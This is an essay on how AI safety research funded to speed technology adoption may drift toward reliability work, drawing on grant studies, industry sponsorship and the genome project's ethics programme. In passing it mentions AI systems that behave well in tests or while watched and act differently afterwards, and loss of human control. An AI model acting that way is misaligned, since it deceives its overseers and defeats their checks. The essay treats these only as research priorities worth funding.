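# What happens to safety research funded as an enabler of technology adoption

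## What does it mean to fund safety research because it helps adoption?

Safety research is the study of how a technology can do harm and how to prevent it. Governments that promote a technology often fund such research too. They may justify the spending by arguing that the harm matters in itself, or that people will not buy and use what they distrust, so research on the dangers speeds adoption. In artificial intelligence, ministers and their advisers now rely heavily on the second argument.

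The British government argued that safety research helps adoption when it launched a £15 million fund in the summer of 2025 for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes the launch statement: "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption." Britain's AI minister made the argument again the following February, in terms of trust, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Australian minister Andrew Charlton has called trust the one thing that makes the benefits of AI possible. Scientists also make this argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors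 from companies, universities and government institutes, states that uncertainty about safety "is itself holding back adoption."

Surveys give some support to the idea that safety research helps adoption. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues for building public trust to accelerate adoption. In its survey of 3,727 British adults, 38 percent named a lack of trust in AI outputs as the main barrier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. People who distrust outputs, such as answers, summaries or code, are presumably worried about wrong ones, and their replies don't show much about whether they fear that humans could lose control of AI. Alignment research covers both worries, so the reason for funding it might matter.

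### Two reasons, two rankings

One reason to fund safety research is that it will lead people to trust, buy and use a technology. Another is that the harm is worth preventing, whatever the effect on adoption. The 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research from Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropy, is an example of the second, since it starts from the risk that very capable AI systems could be misaligned.

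A hypothetical ministry has £1 million and two proposals, each needing the full amount. The first team wants to improve an AI tool that drafts a million benefit letters a year, and expects to cut its error rate from 4 in 100 letters to 1 in 100. The second team wants to find out whether a future AI system could behave well in tests while hiding that it will act differently afterwards.

If the ministry funds safety research because it helps adoption, it will choose the project that brings in more users, which is clearly the one that improves the letters. Clerks will notice better letters and use the tool more. Hardly anyone refuses to use it today because of deception by systems that do not exist yet, and a worrying result from research on such deception might even put people off.

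If the ministry funds safety research to prevent harm, it has to estimate damage. The first project prevents 30,000 wrong letters in a year, which is worth £3 million if each letter does £100 of harm. If the second project lowers the chance of a £100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000, it is worth £10 million and ranks first. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 100,000, it is worth £1 million, and the first project ranks higher again. So a funder who cares only about harm need not favour preventing the remote catastrophe. But this funder counts the size of the disaster directly, while a ministry that counts users considers it only as far as it affects use.

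The second project may well affect use. Casper and colleagues point out that a few notorious incidents anywhere could create enough unease to deny everyone the benefits, so a ministry that looked twenty years ahead might fund the project to guard against a backlash. But the ministry would still be protecting the market, so it would value the project by the business that could otherwise be lost, which might be a small part of the harm. It would also need to care about customers well beyond the next budget.

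Funders seldom separate the two reasons. In its February 2026 release, the UK government promised more confidence and faster adoption, but also warned that without progress on alignment, powerful models could act in ways hard to anticipate or control.

### What the money can buy

The letters in the example call for reliability work, meaning research on failures that users meet in ordinary use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They examine whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it can handle small changes such as a reworded request, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. To measure consistency across repeated runs, they run each task several times and compute (2p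 − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the score measures only consistency.

Catastrophic-risk work concerns rare or future failures that would cause very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as the meltdown of a reactor core or the loss of human control over AI. Rabanser and colleagues give a good reason to treat it separately. They leave the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would still look fine on average. They also exclude deliberate attacks and an AI system's values. A funder could therefore pay for research that greatly improves the overall score and learn nothing about loss of control.

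Alignment falls into both categories. In their glossary, Casper and colleagues define it as making AI meet intended "behaviour, goals, and values," and add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. By that behavioural standard, a chatbot that follows instructions more faithfully is better aligned, and customers will notice the improvement. But a system that behaves well only while somebody is watching would satisfy the same customers. Casper and colleagues introduce their policy priorities for AI agents in the economy by calling reliability and security concerns leading bottlenecks to adoption. They introduce their priorities on loss of control by saying that developers now use AI to automate parts of safety and oversight, and that those systems must remain controllable. Two passages in one document prove little about budgets, but the adoption argument fits work on reliability and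 security more naturally than work on loss of control.

Public acceptance is people's willingness to live with a technology, whether or not they adopt it themselves. A household does not adopt a nuclear reactor, but it can object to one nearby. Research can support acceptance by finding out what people object to and addressing it, or by finding out how to persuade them to drop their objections.

Some programmes protect their safety money with a set-aside, a fixed share of a technology programme's budget that pays only for studying its risks or social effects. The model is the genome project's set-aside, which was at first 3 percent and later at least 5. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, discusses similar proposals for AI, which would reserve a minimum share of companies' computing power for safety research, and asks whether customers or the developers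 of stronger models should give it up. A set-aside fixes the amount, but the home agency, the body that holds the money and decides who gets it, still chooses the projects.

### Four things that could happen to the research

If a government starts to justify a safety programme on the grounds that it helps adoption, the programme's research questions might change. It might fund more studies of wrong answers and fewer of loss of control. This is agenda shift, and it can happen even if every study is honest and competent.

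Economists and sociologists have measured how readily researchers follow money to a new topic, with mixed results. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of American scientists who won energy grants with those of similar scientists who did not. The winners' research moved closer to the topic of the grant, most of all under ARPA-E, an agency that aims to draw newcomers into clean energy. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) studied 10,475 British grant holders and found that those whose funder had set the aims changed topic more than those who had proposed their own. Both groups tended to drift back when the money ran out. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a RoRI study of Norwegian and Swiss grants, found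 no clear evidence that targeted money produced larger shifts than untargeted money, although the papers that credited a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus.

The effects may be modest because it takes a lot of money to make scientists change direction, as the economist Kyle Myers found in work summarised in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). However, all of these studies follow individual researchers, and a programme can change its agenda without redirecting any researchers, by picking different applicants.

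A second possibility is that researchers study the same questions but soften their findings, by delaying an awkward result or wording it more gently. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* treats this "funding effect," the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor, as separate from shifts in research agendas. The two problems need different remedies, because a rule that guarantees the right to publish doesn't help when a study was never funded.

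Some researchers report that government funders also try to suppress or alter their work. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published trials on smoking, diet and similar health behaviour. Of the 98 who answered the relevant questions, 18 reported at least one such attempt by a funder. The rate was 28 percent when the money came from a government body whose main business was not research, and 19 percent when it came from a dedicated research agency. One would expect a difference in that direction if the type of agency matters, but the sample is far too small to settle the question, since the 95 percent interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 12.10. The survey also could not reach researchers whose trials were never published.

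Researchers may also relabel the work they already do in the funder's terms. Slate (2016) reported that a contributor's colleague had called nanotechnology "a 14-letter fast-track to funding," and that scientists still admitted in private that the word was a convenient name for what they had been doing for years. Researchers also drop labels. Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026) cites a count by the news site Grist, which found that 889 of the foundation's grants mentioned climate change in their titles or abstracts in 2023, compared with 148 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects fewer approvals, but part reflects a change in wording. "Extreme weather" became more common over the same period, and the Illinois state climatologist described grants that plainly studied climate change, avoided the phrase and went through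 without trouble. Word counts alone would therefore overstate how much the research agenda changed.

A new label can later affect the field that adopts it. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, argue that terms like "nanotechnology" first bring money into a field and then put its members under pressure to be relevant to the promise that attracted the money. In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a nanoscientist describes coming to a similar view. Asked what would happen if the nano funding dried up, he first thought that everyone would relabel their work again and carry on. On reflection, he decided that the boom had shifted what his colleagues admired from testing theories towards building devices that do something.

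The last possibility is that only the public justification changes. Officials talk about adoption because it appeals to the finance ministry, but the same panel funds the same projects as before. Similarly, *Safetywashing (2024)* describes companies that present ordinary capability gains as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise whenever a model becomes more capable.

### Telling them apart

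Four kinds of record are useful, mainly when compared over time: the funder's stated reason, the call for proposals, the portfolio (the full list of funded projects) and the identity of the home agency. If the stated reason changes while the call and the portfolio stay the same, only the presentation of the programme has changed. If project titles change but the same groups go on using the same methods on the same problems, that is relabelling. Agenda shift requires a change in the content of the funded projects. The adoption justification is a more plausible cause of that change if it came first and if similar programmes without it did not change. None of these records will show whether findings were softened. Detecting that requires comparing research plans with published results, or asking the researchers, as McCrabb and colleagues did.

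Drift is a shift in the research agenda toward near-term reliability and public acceptance and away from catastrophic risk, caused partly by the adoption justification. A speech about trust is poor evidence of drift. For example, British ministers defended the fund run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, as a route to adoption, but its call for research, in AISI's *Our priority research areas*, used the language of harm prevention. The call was for research on how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

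Nobody can observe what the same government would have funded for another reason, or whether it would have funded anything. Madsen and Nielsen could match thousands of grant holders with one another, but there is only one British alignment fund. A government that talks about adoption may have preferred reliability work all along, in which case the talk reflects that preference. The share of a programme's budget that goes to catastrophic risk can also mislead. If adoption arguments persuade a finance ministry to fund a £20 million programme, and a tenth of it goes to catastrophic risk, the subject gets £2 million. A programme devoted entirely to catastrophic risk would spend half as much if it could raise only £1 million.

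Older technologies have longer records. Three matter most here, and a different question was at risk of neglect in each. The Human Genome Project, which read the human DNA sequence between 1990 and 2003, created the first federal set-aside of this kind in the United States. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes gaps in its coverage of social questions. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre, raised the technical question of what the new particles do in bodies and in the environment, while governments were promoting the industry. Nuclear power is closest to the worry about AI, because the American agency that promoted reactors also paid for research on how one might melt down.

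## Why would the reason for funding change the research?

When a minister calls safety research a route to adoption, other people still choose the projects. Officials write the call for proposals, researchers decide whether to apply, reviewers score the applications, and a few years later the home agency decides which groups to keep. The minister's reason changes the research only if some of these people act on it, and at each step they may have grounds to ignore it.

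### From a speech to a portfolio

Officials who expect to be judged on adoption could fill the call for proposals with problems that users complain about, or make every applicant explain how the work will help people use the technology. Specialists who draft the call may instead list the questions they already thought important. That may be why the British alignment call kept the language of harm prevention while ministers talked about adoption.

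The wording of a funding call can influence the research of rejected applicants. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. They measured how closely scientists' publications resembled the text of each call before and after it appeared. Over five years, applicants moved closer to the call than similar scientists who had not applied, by 12.3 percent of a standard deviation. Rejected applicants alone moved 11.6 percent closer, and funded applicants did not move significantly further than they did. Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives people ideas and contacts that they then pursue with other funding, but concede that some applicants may have proposed work already under way. If their explanation is right, a call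 built around technology adoption could affect more research than it funds, although the shift is small.

Who applies probably matters more. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, invited applications on particular topics. Money made them somewhat more likely to apply, but a topic's similarity to their past work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's summary, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So a call for research on everyday faults will mostly attract people who already study everyday faults. They may also be good at it, as Myers estimates that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

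Universities can also steer researchers toward funders' priorities. The University of Utah's *Message from the vice president for research from signal to strategy* describes building teams around areas of growing federal investment. But a researcher with other funding can ignore the call for proposals or submit an unchanged plan with a new opening paragraph about adoption.

Reviewers then score the proposals. Suppose a panel awards up to ten points for scientific quality and up to ten for benefit to users within three years. An excellent proposal on a remote disaster gets 9 and 2, while a decent proposal on common errors gets 7 and 7 and wins by 14 points to 11. The same reviewers, scoring just as honestly, would choose the first proposal if they scored quality alone.

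Reviewers may care more about their discipline's standards than about the funder's purpose. Mancuso and Broström consider this as an explanation for why the Swedish winners' research moved no closer to the calls than the losers' did. They doubt it, because the panels that chose the winners had also helped to design the calls. They think it more likely that the contracts were loose and the winners' interests changed. They also allow that the panels may have favoured projects already under way, which would have left the winners free to turn to something else soon afterwards. Loose contracts would give any funder less influence over the research, including one who wants more adoption.

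### What a five-year programme can see

Once the research is under way, the agency has to decide what counts as a result. If it wants adoption, it will look at error rates, complaints and numbers of users. A team that discovers a danger but no remedy may well reduce the number of users, even though a funder who wants to prevent harm would count the discovery as a success.

Research on catastrophic risk is also hard to evaluate. Suppose a disaster has a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens at least once during a five-year programme is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1 percent. If the research is very successful and halves the yearly risk, the five-year chance falls to about half a percent. Even without the research, about 99 programmes out of 100 would pass without a disaster, so an official can't tell from five quiet years whether the research worked.

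By contrast, a fault that occurs once in every thousand uses will appear about ten times a day if people use the tool 10,000 times a day. Researchers who halve the rate can show the improvement within a week, when about 35 failures will occur instead of 70.

Rare disasters are hard to observe whether a funder cares about harm or adoption. A funder who cares only about harm has to look for other evidence, such as near misses, failed tests or simulated accidents. An agency that cares about adoption already has usage figures, which are easy to collect and measure what it was told to increase. Catastrophic-risk researchers can reduce this difference if the agency agrees in advance to count a new test or a well-documented near miss as a result.

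A mild preference at each renewal can add up to a large shift in what a programme funds. For example, a programme might start with equal numbers of groups working on reliability and on catastrophic risk, and take on no new ones. If it keeps 80 percent of the reliability groups and 60 percent of the catastrophic risk groups at each renewal, catastrophic risk will account for about 30 percent of the remaining groups after three renewals, even if nobody announces a change of policy.

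Scientists sometimes lose funding by staying with a topic. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) follows American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China. As relations between the two countries worsened, these scientists had more trouble getting funded and tended to change their topics. Those who stayed closer to their earlier work lost more funding. The pressure came from political suspicion, so the case doesn't show that an adoption goal would have the same effect.

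### Do the two kinds of work compete?

Whether extra reward for reliability comes at the expense of work on catastrophic risk depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other. A standard economic way to think about this comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* considers an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. One example is a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not qualities like curiosity and creative thinking. If teaching the basics makes creative thinking harder to teach, higher pay for scores draws teachers away from it, and the school may do better to pay a flat wage. If teaching the basics makes creative thinking easier to teach, the school has more reason to pay for scores.

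A simplified version of their model applies the idea to safety research. It leaves out measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk, both of which matter in the original, and its numbers are only illustrative.

A researcher puts effort t1 into reliability and t2 into catastrophic risk. Each unit of effort earns a reward, b1 for reliability and b2 for catastrophic risk. The rewards can include grants, jobs and the respect of colleagues. The effort costs the researcher

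½(t1² + t2²) + g·t1·t2

where g is a number between −1 and 1. If g is positive, the two kinds of work are substitutes: doing more of one makes the other costlier, perhaps because both need the same staff and computers. If g is negative, they are complements: doing more of one makes the other cheaper, perhaps because a method for tracing how a system reaches its answers helps with both.

The researcher chooses t1 and t2 to make the total reward, b1·t1 + b2·t2, exceed the cost by as much as possible. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task brings in exactly what it costs:

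b1 = t1 + g·t2

b2 = t2 + g·t1

Multiplying the equation for b2 by g and subtracting it from the equation for b1 gets rid of t2 and leaves b1 − g·b2 = (1 − g²)·t1. The same steps with the tasks swapped give t2. The solution is

t1 = (b1 − g·b2)/(1 − g²)

t2 = (b2 − g·b1)/(1 − g²)

as long as both are positive. If the formula makes t2 negative, the researcher does no catastrophic-risk work at all.

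Suppose the reward for reliability is 1. The table gives the efforts for several values of the other reward and of g.

| Relation between the two kinds of work | g | b2 | Reliability effort, t1 | Catastrophic-risk effort, t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Complements, no reward for catastrophic-risk work | −0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

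When the two are substitutes, the researcher does no catastrophic-risk work, even though it still pays half as much as reliability work. When they are complements, the researcher does a fair amount of it for no reward, because it makes the reliability work easier. The dispute over the adoption justification therefore depends on whether g is positive or negative. Many people who defend it for AI believe that g is negative, since they expect a better-aligned system to be more useful. If they are right, paying more for reliability raises t2, but if g is positive, it lowers t2 even when the reward for catastrophic-risk work stays the same.

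The effect also depends on where the extra reward comes from. If both rewards start at 0.5 and the two kinds of work are complements (g = −0.5), t2 is 1. If a government then raises the reward for reliability to 1 with new money, t2 rises to 1.33. If it instead moves the whole reward for catastrophic-risk work to reliability, t2 falls to 0.67. In this model, moving reward from catastrophic risk to reliability one for one always lowers t2, even when the two kinds of work are complements. An advocate who relies on a negative g therefore needs the adoption argument to bring in new money, or at least to leave existing funding for catastrophic-risk work in place.

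The model also favors complements by letting the researcher work more on everything. Total effort in the table doubles from 1.5 when the tasks are independent to 3 when they are complements, which isn't possible for people whose time is already full. Holmstrom and Milgrom work mainly with a stricter case, in which the worker's cost depends only on total effort. That case is g = 1 in the formula above, and the researcher then puts all their effort into whichever task pays more.

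A single g for all catastrophic-risk work is too simple, because research on how a system reaches its answers might well reduce ordinary mistakes, while research on whether a system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards might do little to reduce them. A researcher who earned nothing for catastrophic-risk work would choose the parts that helped with reliability and drop the rest, so some dangers could go unstudied even if g were negative on average. When an employer can measure one task much better than another, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the tasks to different people and rewarding the easily measured work more strongly.

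### What commercial sponsors do to research agendas

The best-studied sponsors with an interest in adoption are companies. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises Alice Fabbri and colleagues' review of 36 studies on how companies influence research agendas. Nineteen studies compared research topics across sponsors and showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Medical companies funded work on drugs and devices, and food companies funded work on single nutrients, which a manufacturer can add to a product, more than work on whole diets. Seven studies used internal company documents, which describe deliberate efforts to build research agendas that would support a company's policy positions and protect it from lawsuits. The remaining ten drew on researchers' accounts of their experience. These researchers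 linked industry money with a move towards applied, commercial work. They disagreed about whether industry should have a say, and their views tended to differ according to whether they accepted its money.

Some of the sponsored research was about real hazards. Lisa Bero, who worked on the review, describes the Center for Indoor Air Research in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five tobacco companies funded research on indoor air through the center. Its peer-reviewed projects covered topics such as carpet fumes, and none focused on secondhand smoke. The center funded other projects on secondhand smoke, but these were used in court cases and never appeared in the scientific literature. Bero calls the carpet studies "distracting research" because they drew attention away from the harm of the sponsor's own product. A portfolio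 can evidently contain plenty of sound safety research and still miss the main danger.

Companies also pay for research on their own products' risks. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* covers 72 articles about cannabis whose authors had funding from, or other ties to, Canadian cannabis companies. Ten of them dealt with safety and harms, including impaired driving and interactions with other drugs. About a fifth treated cannabis as a possible therapy. Without a matching set of independent articles, we can't tell whether the companies neglected safety, but the ten articles show that an industry eager to grow doesn't always avoid the subject.

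Other researchers have concluded that commercial ties have not skewed academic agendas much. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, cite studies on both sides. They point out that both sets of studies relied on surveys, interviews and case studies, and that researchers may not notice what has influenced their choice of questions. They instead analysed 95,415 articles from 30 leading biomedical journals. Large drug companies appeared among the 200 most prominent institutions, and the most common terms leaned heavily towards molecular biology and cancer. Corporate influence could explain this pattern, but companies and universities may simply have found the same subjects promising.

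The 19 comparisons that Fabbri and colleagues found have a similar weakness. If food companies fund more studies of single nutrients, they may have changed some scientists' minds or found scientists who already wanted to do those studies. Which one happened makes little difference to the portfolio, but it matters a good deal for predicting what a funder could do to a whole field, because a sponsor who only picks among existing researchers leaves everyone else's work unchanged.

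Most of this evidence concerns companies, and governments have other motives. A ministry has no product to sell, and voters may punish it for a disaster. But a ministry that has promised growth from a new technology has some of the same reasons as a company to prefer research that helps uptake. Research on government influence is less developed. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes a review that set out partly to establish how much literature on the subject exists. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of early-career researchers who took money from the alcohol industry, notes that little research exists on how people decide whether to seek such funding.

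### New questions or new words?

If the funder's reason does reach researchers, they can change what they study or change how they describe it, which is much easier. The 2018 working version of Myers's paper, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers also found that winners of targeted grants at first published work close to the call, then moved away from it within about five years. Researchers may have a good professional reason not to change direction, too. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that their research may have less impact when targeted funding moves them away from familiar areas.

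Both the price that Myers estimated and the behaviour of the Swedish winners suggest that scientists may relabel their work more often than they redirect it. The Swedish evidence is mixed, since the applicants as a group did move towards the calls. But if scientists who are paid to change topic produce roughly what the rejected applicants produced, the money itself may have had little effect on the research.

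Recent NIH grants show how much the wording of research can change. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines grants from before and after the agency began in 2025 to demand the removal of language about diversity, equity and inclusion. The share of new awards containing at least one term from a list that NIH later used for screening rose from 6.4 percent in 2015 to 15.8 percent in 2024. The same investigators had increased their use of these terms, which suggests that they were following fashion at least as much as taking up new subjects. Then the pressure reversed, and among continuing grants whose 2024 summaries had contained a listed term, 39.7 percent had none left in 2025, compared with 0.08 percent the year before.

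The official spending record changed when grant summaries were reworded. NIH uses software to sort grants into spending categories based on their text. Among continuing projects in its minority health category, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7 percent of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The projects kept their funding, and reviewers who did not know which category each project was in judged that 42 of 50 randomly chosen projects that had dropped out this way had met the definition in 2024. The spending figures would therefore have shown a collapse in minority health research that may largely not have happened.

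Xie and colleagues cannot say how much of the research itself stayed the same, because they studied documents and did not observe the laboratories and clinics. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a population's name and found that 49 had recast their aims concerning that population. Some of those scientists may have changed their plans, and others only the wording.

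There is also evidence that government pressure changes some of the questions researchers ask. In early 2025 the press published a list of words that American agencies were flagging in grant documents. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, collected 28,081 economics working papers from 2020 to mid-2026 and compared economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money with economists at American universities that depend on it less. At the more dependent universities, the share of papers that used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points relative to the others. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of those topics. The effect also extended to papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests self-censorship rather than a simple response to cancelled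 grants.

This is probably the strongest sign in these studies that scientists may change their questions to suit a government, but it has limits. The count begins with flagged words, so an economist who asked the same question in different words could drop out of it. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors by their own university alone, the effect fell to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. A threat to withdraw money from disfavoured subjects also puts more pressure on researchers than a minister's hope that safety research will help adoption. That hope would probably affect established researchers less, and work more through who applies and who gets renewed.

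Relabelling can help catastrophic-risk work, because a researcher who studies loss of control over AI can describe the project as a contribution to public trust and carry on with it. It can also hurt that work if researchers who improve ordinary performance call their projects safety research and take money from the safety budget. Agencies similarly counted some projects that had little to do with risk as nanotechnology safety research.

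## What did the genome project's ethics money study, and what did it leave out?

The Human Genome Project's set-aside for ethics dates from a press conference on 1 October 1988. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, was taking charge of the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and he told a reporter that he would spend part of the budget on studying the project's effects on society. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science* (Juengst 1996), the announcement surprised the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH as much as it surprised other scientists. Eric Juengst became the first chief of the resulting programme, known as ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications). Planning reports had already described such problems, but nobody had proposed that the project itself pay for work on them.

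### Watson's reasons

Watson gave more than one reason. He said that genetic privacy was already a problem and that people would come to associate such problems with the genome project, which suggests he wanted both to prevent harm and to avoid blame. But he added, in a passage that Hanna (1995) quotes, "People are afraid of genetic knowledge instead of seeing it as an opportunity." This is close to the adoption justification, since it treats fear as something that keeps people from a useful technology.

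Watson was also protecting the budget. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, was slow to say whether it would pay for ethics research, even after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Watson warned the department that "Congress will chop your head off." The department eventually contributed 3 percent of its genome money.

Some of Watson's colleagues thought the plan would backfire. At a briefing in 1990, a senior NIH official asked why he wanted to subsidise "self-styled 'ethicists'." Watson replied that the cat was already out of the bag, and the official asked why anyone would put the cat on TV. This is a fair objection if the aim is to calm the public, because research on a technology's dangers also publicises them.

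Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's working group, gave the least flattering account of Watson's motives. Dolan and colleagues repeat her report that he told a meeting, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done." She said he added that if the group did do something, he wanted it to be wrong, and that he wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child star, to head it. Watson may have been joking, and Andrews had fallen out with the programme's managers before she published the story. His actions mostly suggest that he did want the group to accomplish something. He insisted on including Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist sceptical of the genome project, and urged the members to be more ambitious.

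Juengst offers two interpretations of the set-aside. The generous one is that responsible scientists want to know how their work will affect people. The cynical one is that they want a society in which genetics can flourish, so it makes sense for them to treat public fears like any other bottleneck. Both interpretations assume that genome research is worth doing, and Juengst concedes that this ruled out some questions from the start. The programme could not sensibly fund a study of whether the government should have spent the genome money on something else. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two of its early grantees, found this unremarkable because they thought the project was the wrong body to fund an objective assessment of its own priority.

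### How the money grew and who chose the projects

NIH began by giving ELSI research 3 percent of its genome budget and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum. Because ELSI funding was set as a share of the genome budget, it grew with that budget, from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) reports that the programme had spent nearly $317 million on more than 480 projects by 2014. That is a large sum for ethics research but a small one for genomics. Juengst points out that the programme had spent a little over $10 million in total by 1993, as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received in that year.

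The law left the choice of projects largely to the NIH genome centre, which in 1997 became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Scholars sent in proposals, a panel of reviewers scored them, and the centre's advisory council reviewed them again. NIH assembled a different panel for each application because the subjects varied so much. Hanna complained that as a result nobody had a view of the whole portfolio. She also noted how small the first group of winners was. Nearly $900,000 went to eight white men, all specialists in genetics and ethics, for projects with similar titles, along the lines of "Ethical Implications of Genetic Testing" and "Legal Issues in Genetic Tests".

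The 1990 call for proposals listed nine subjects, including fairness in insurance and employment, the history of eugenics, commercial ownership of genetic data and the meaning of health and disease. That year Representative David Obey pressed Watson to show that the programme would achieve something practical. In response, outside advisers chose four areas for policy work: the introduction of genetic tests into clinics, the privacy of genetic information, discrimination by insurers and employers, and education. Scholars could still apply for grants to study eugenics or commercial ownership, but these were no longer priorities.

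The early portfolio also included a good deal of theory. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen describe projects on equal access to genetic medicine, the dangers of inherited genetic enhancement and the history of eugenics. Both directed the programme, so they have reason to present it well, but they report that critics found much of this work too speculative. They also say that research on bringing genetics into clinical practice was always a high priority and took up a substantial part of the budget.

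We can't tell from a list of topics whether research was funded to protect people or to encourage them to use a technology. Suppose a woman refuses a test for a breast cancer gene because she fears her insurer will learn the result. A law that keeps the result from the insurer protects her from harm and also makes her more likely to take the test, so a funder with either aim would pay for research on such a law. Funders with different aims would choose differently when research might slow a technology down, or when it concerns people who will never be customers.

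### The cystic fibrosis studies

The programme's first large effort dealt with a new test for carriers of cystic fibrosis, a fatal inherited disease. Carriers have one faulty copy of the gene and are healthy, but a child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disease. After researchers found the gene in the late 1980s, doctors could test for carriers in the general population.

The first tests detected only about 70 percent of carriers. If both members of a couple were carriers, and the test missed people independently, it would identify both of them 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so about half of these couples would get at least one falsely reassuring result. Specialists also remembered that earlier screening programmes, such as those for sickle-cell disease in the 1970s, had led to discrimination. Many wanted trials before doctors offered the test to everyone.

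The ELSI working group held a workshop with 12 experts in September 1990 and then asked the genome centre to support trials. The centre called for proposals in April 1991. Late that year it gave eight institutions, by Hanna's count, a total of $1 million to start work in 1992. Boyer and McEwen count seven studies. The researchers were to find out how to help patients understand the test and its results, and how best to protect families from psychological harm, stigma and discrimination.

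These are mostly questions about how to offer a test well, and a clinic would need the answers before introducing it, so in that sense the research helped bring the technology into use. But NIH also wanted to learn whether screening a whole population could be ethically acceptable. The American Society of Human Genetics advised caution until the results were in, so the studies also gave doctors a reason to wait.

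Politicians and companies didn't wait for the research results. In August 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, reported that screening was quickly entering ordinary practice and saw little for Congress to do beyond oversight and regulation. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and found 90 to 95 percent of carriers. At 90 percent, it would identify both members of a carrier couple 81 percent of the time, which weakened much of the argument about accuracy. The research teams had by then been at work for about a year. Hanna expected their results to help counsellors but contribute little to the policy debate.

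Her prediction was too pessimistic. The studies were the basis for a 1997 NIH conference, and two professional colleges used its recommendations in their guidelines for doctors. The research came too late for Congress, but doctors still needed the advice. It also set a precedent. The National Cancer Institute and other parts of NIH went on to study the psychological and social effects of new genetic tests along with their medical accuracy.

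### What went short

Commercial interests got much less attention. Hanna found only one grant directly concerned with the genome project's effect on science itself, a $100,000 award in 1992 to study relations between universities and companies in genetics. The working group's early agenda also omitted patents and scientists' conflicts of interest, which became the first big policy problem the project caused. Watson clashed with the director of NIH, Bernadine Healy, over patents on pieces of genetic code and possible conflicts of interest, and the dispute contributed to his resignation.

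Members of the working group told Hanna that it missed some subjects because its membership was too uniform. One member, Robert Cook-Deegan, said it also assumed that other staff at the genome centre were handling commercial questions. These explanations are more ordinary than the suspicion that a programme inside the genome project avoided subjects that might embarrass it.

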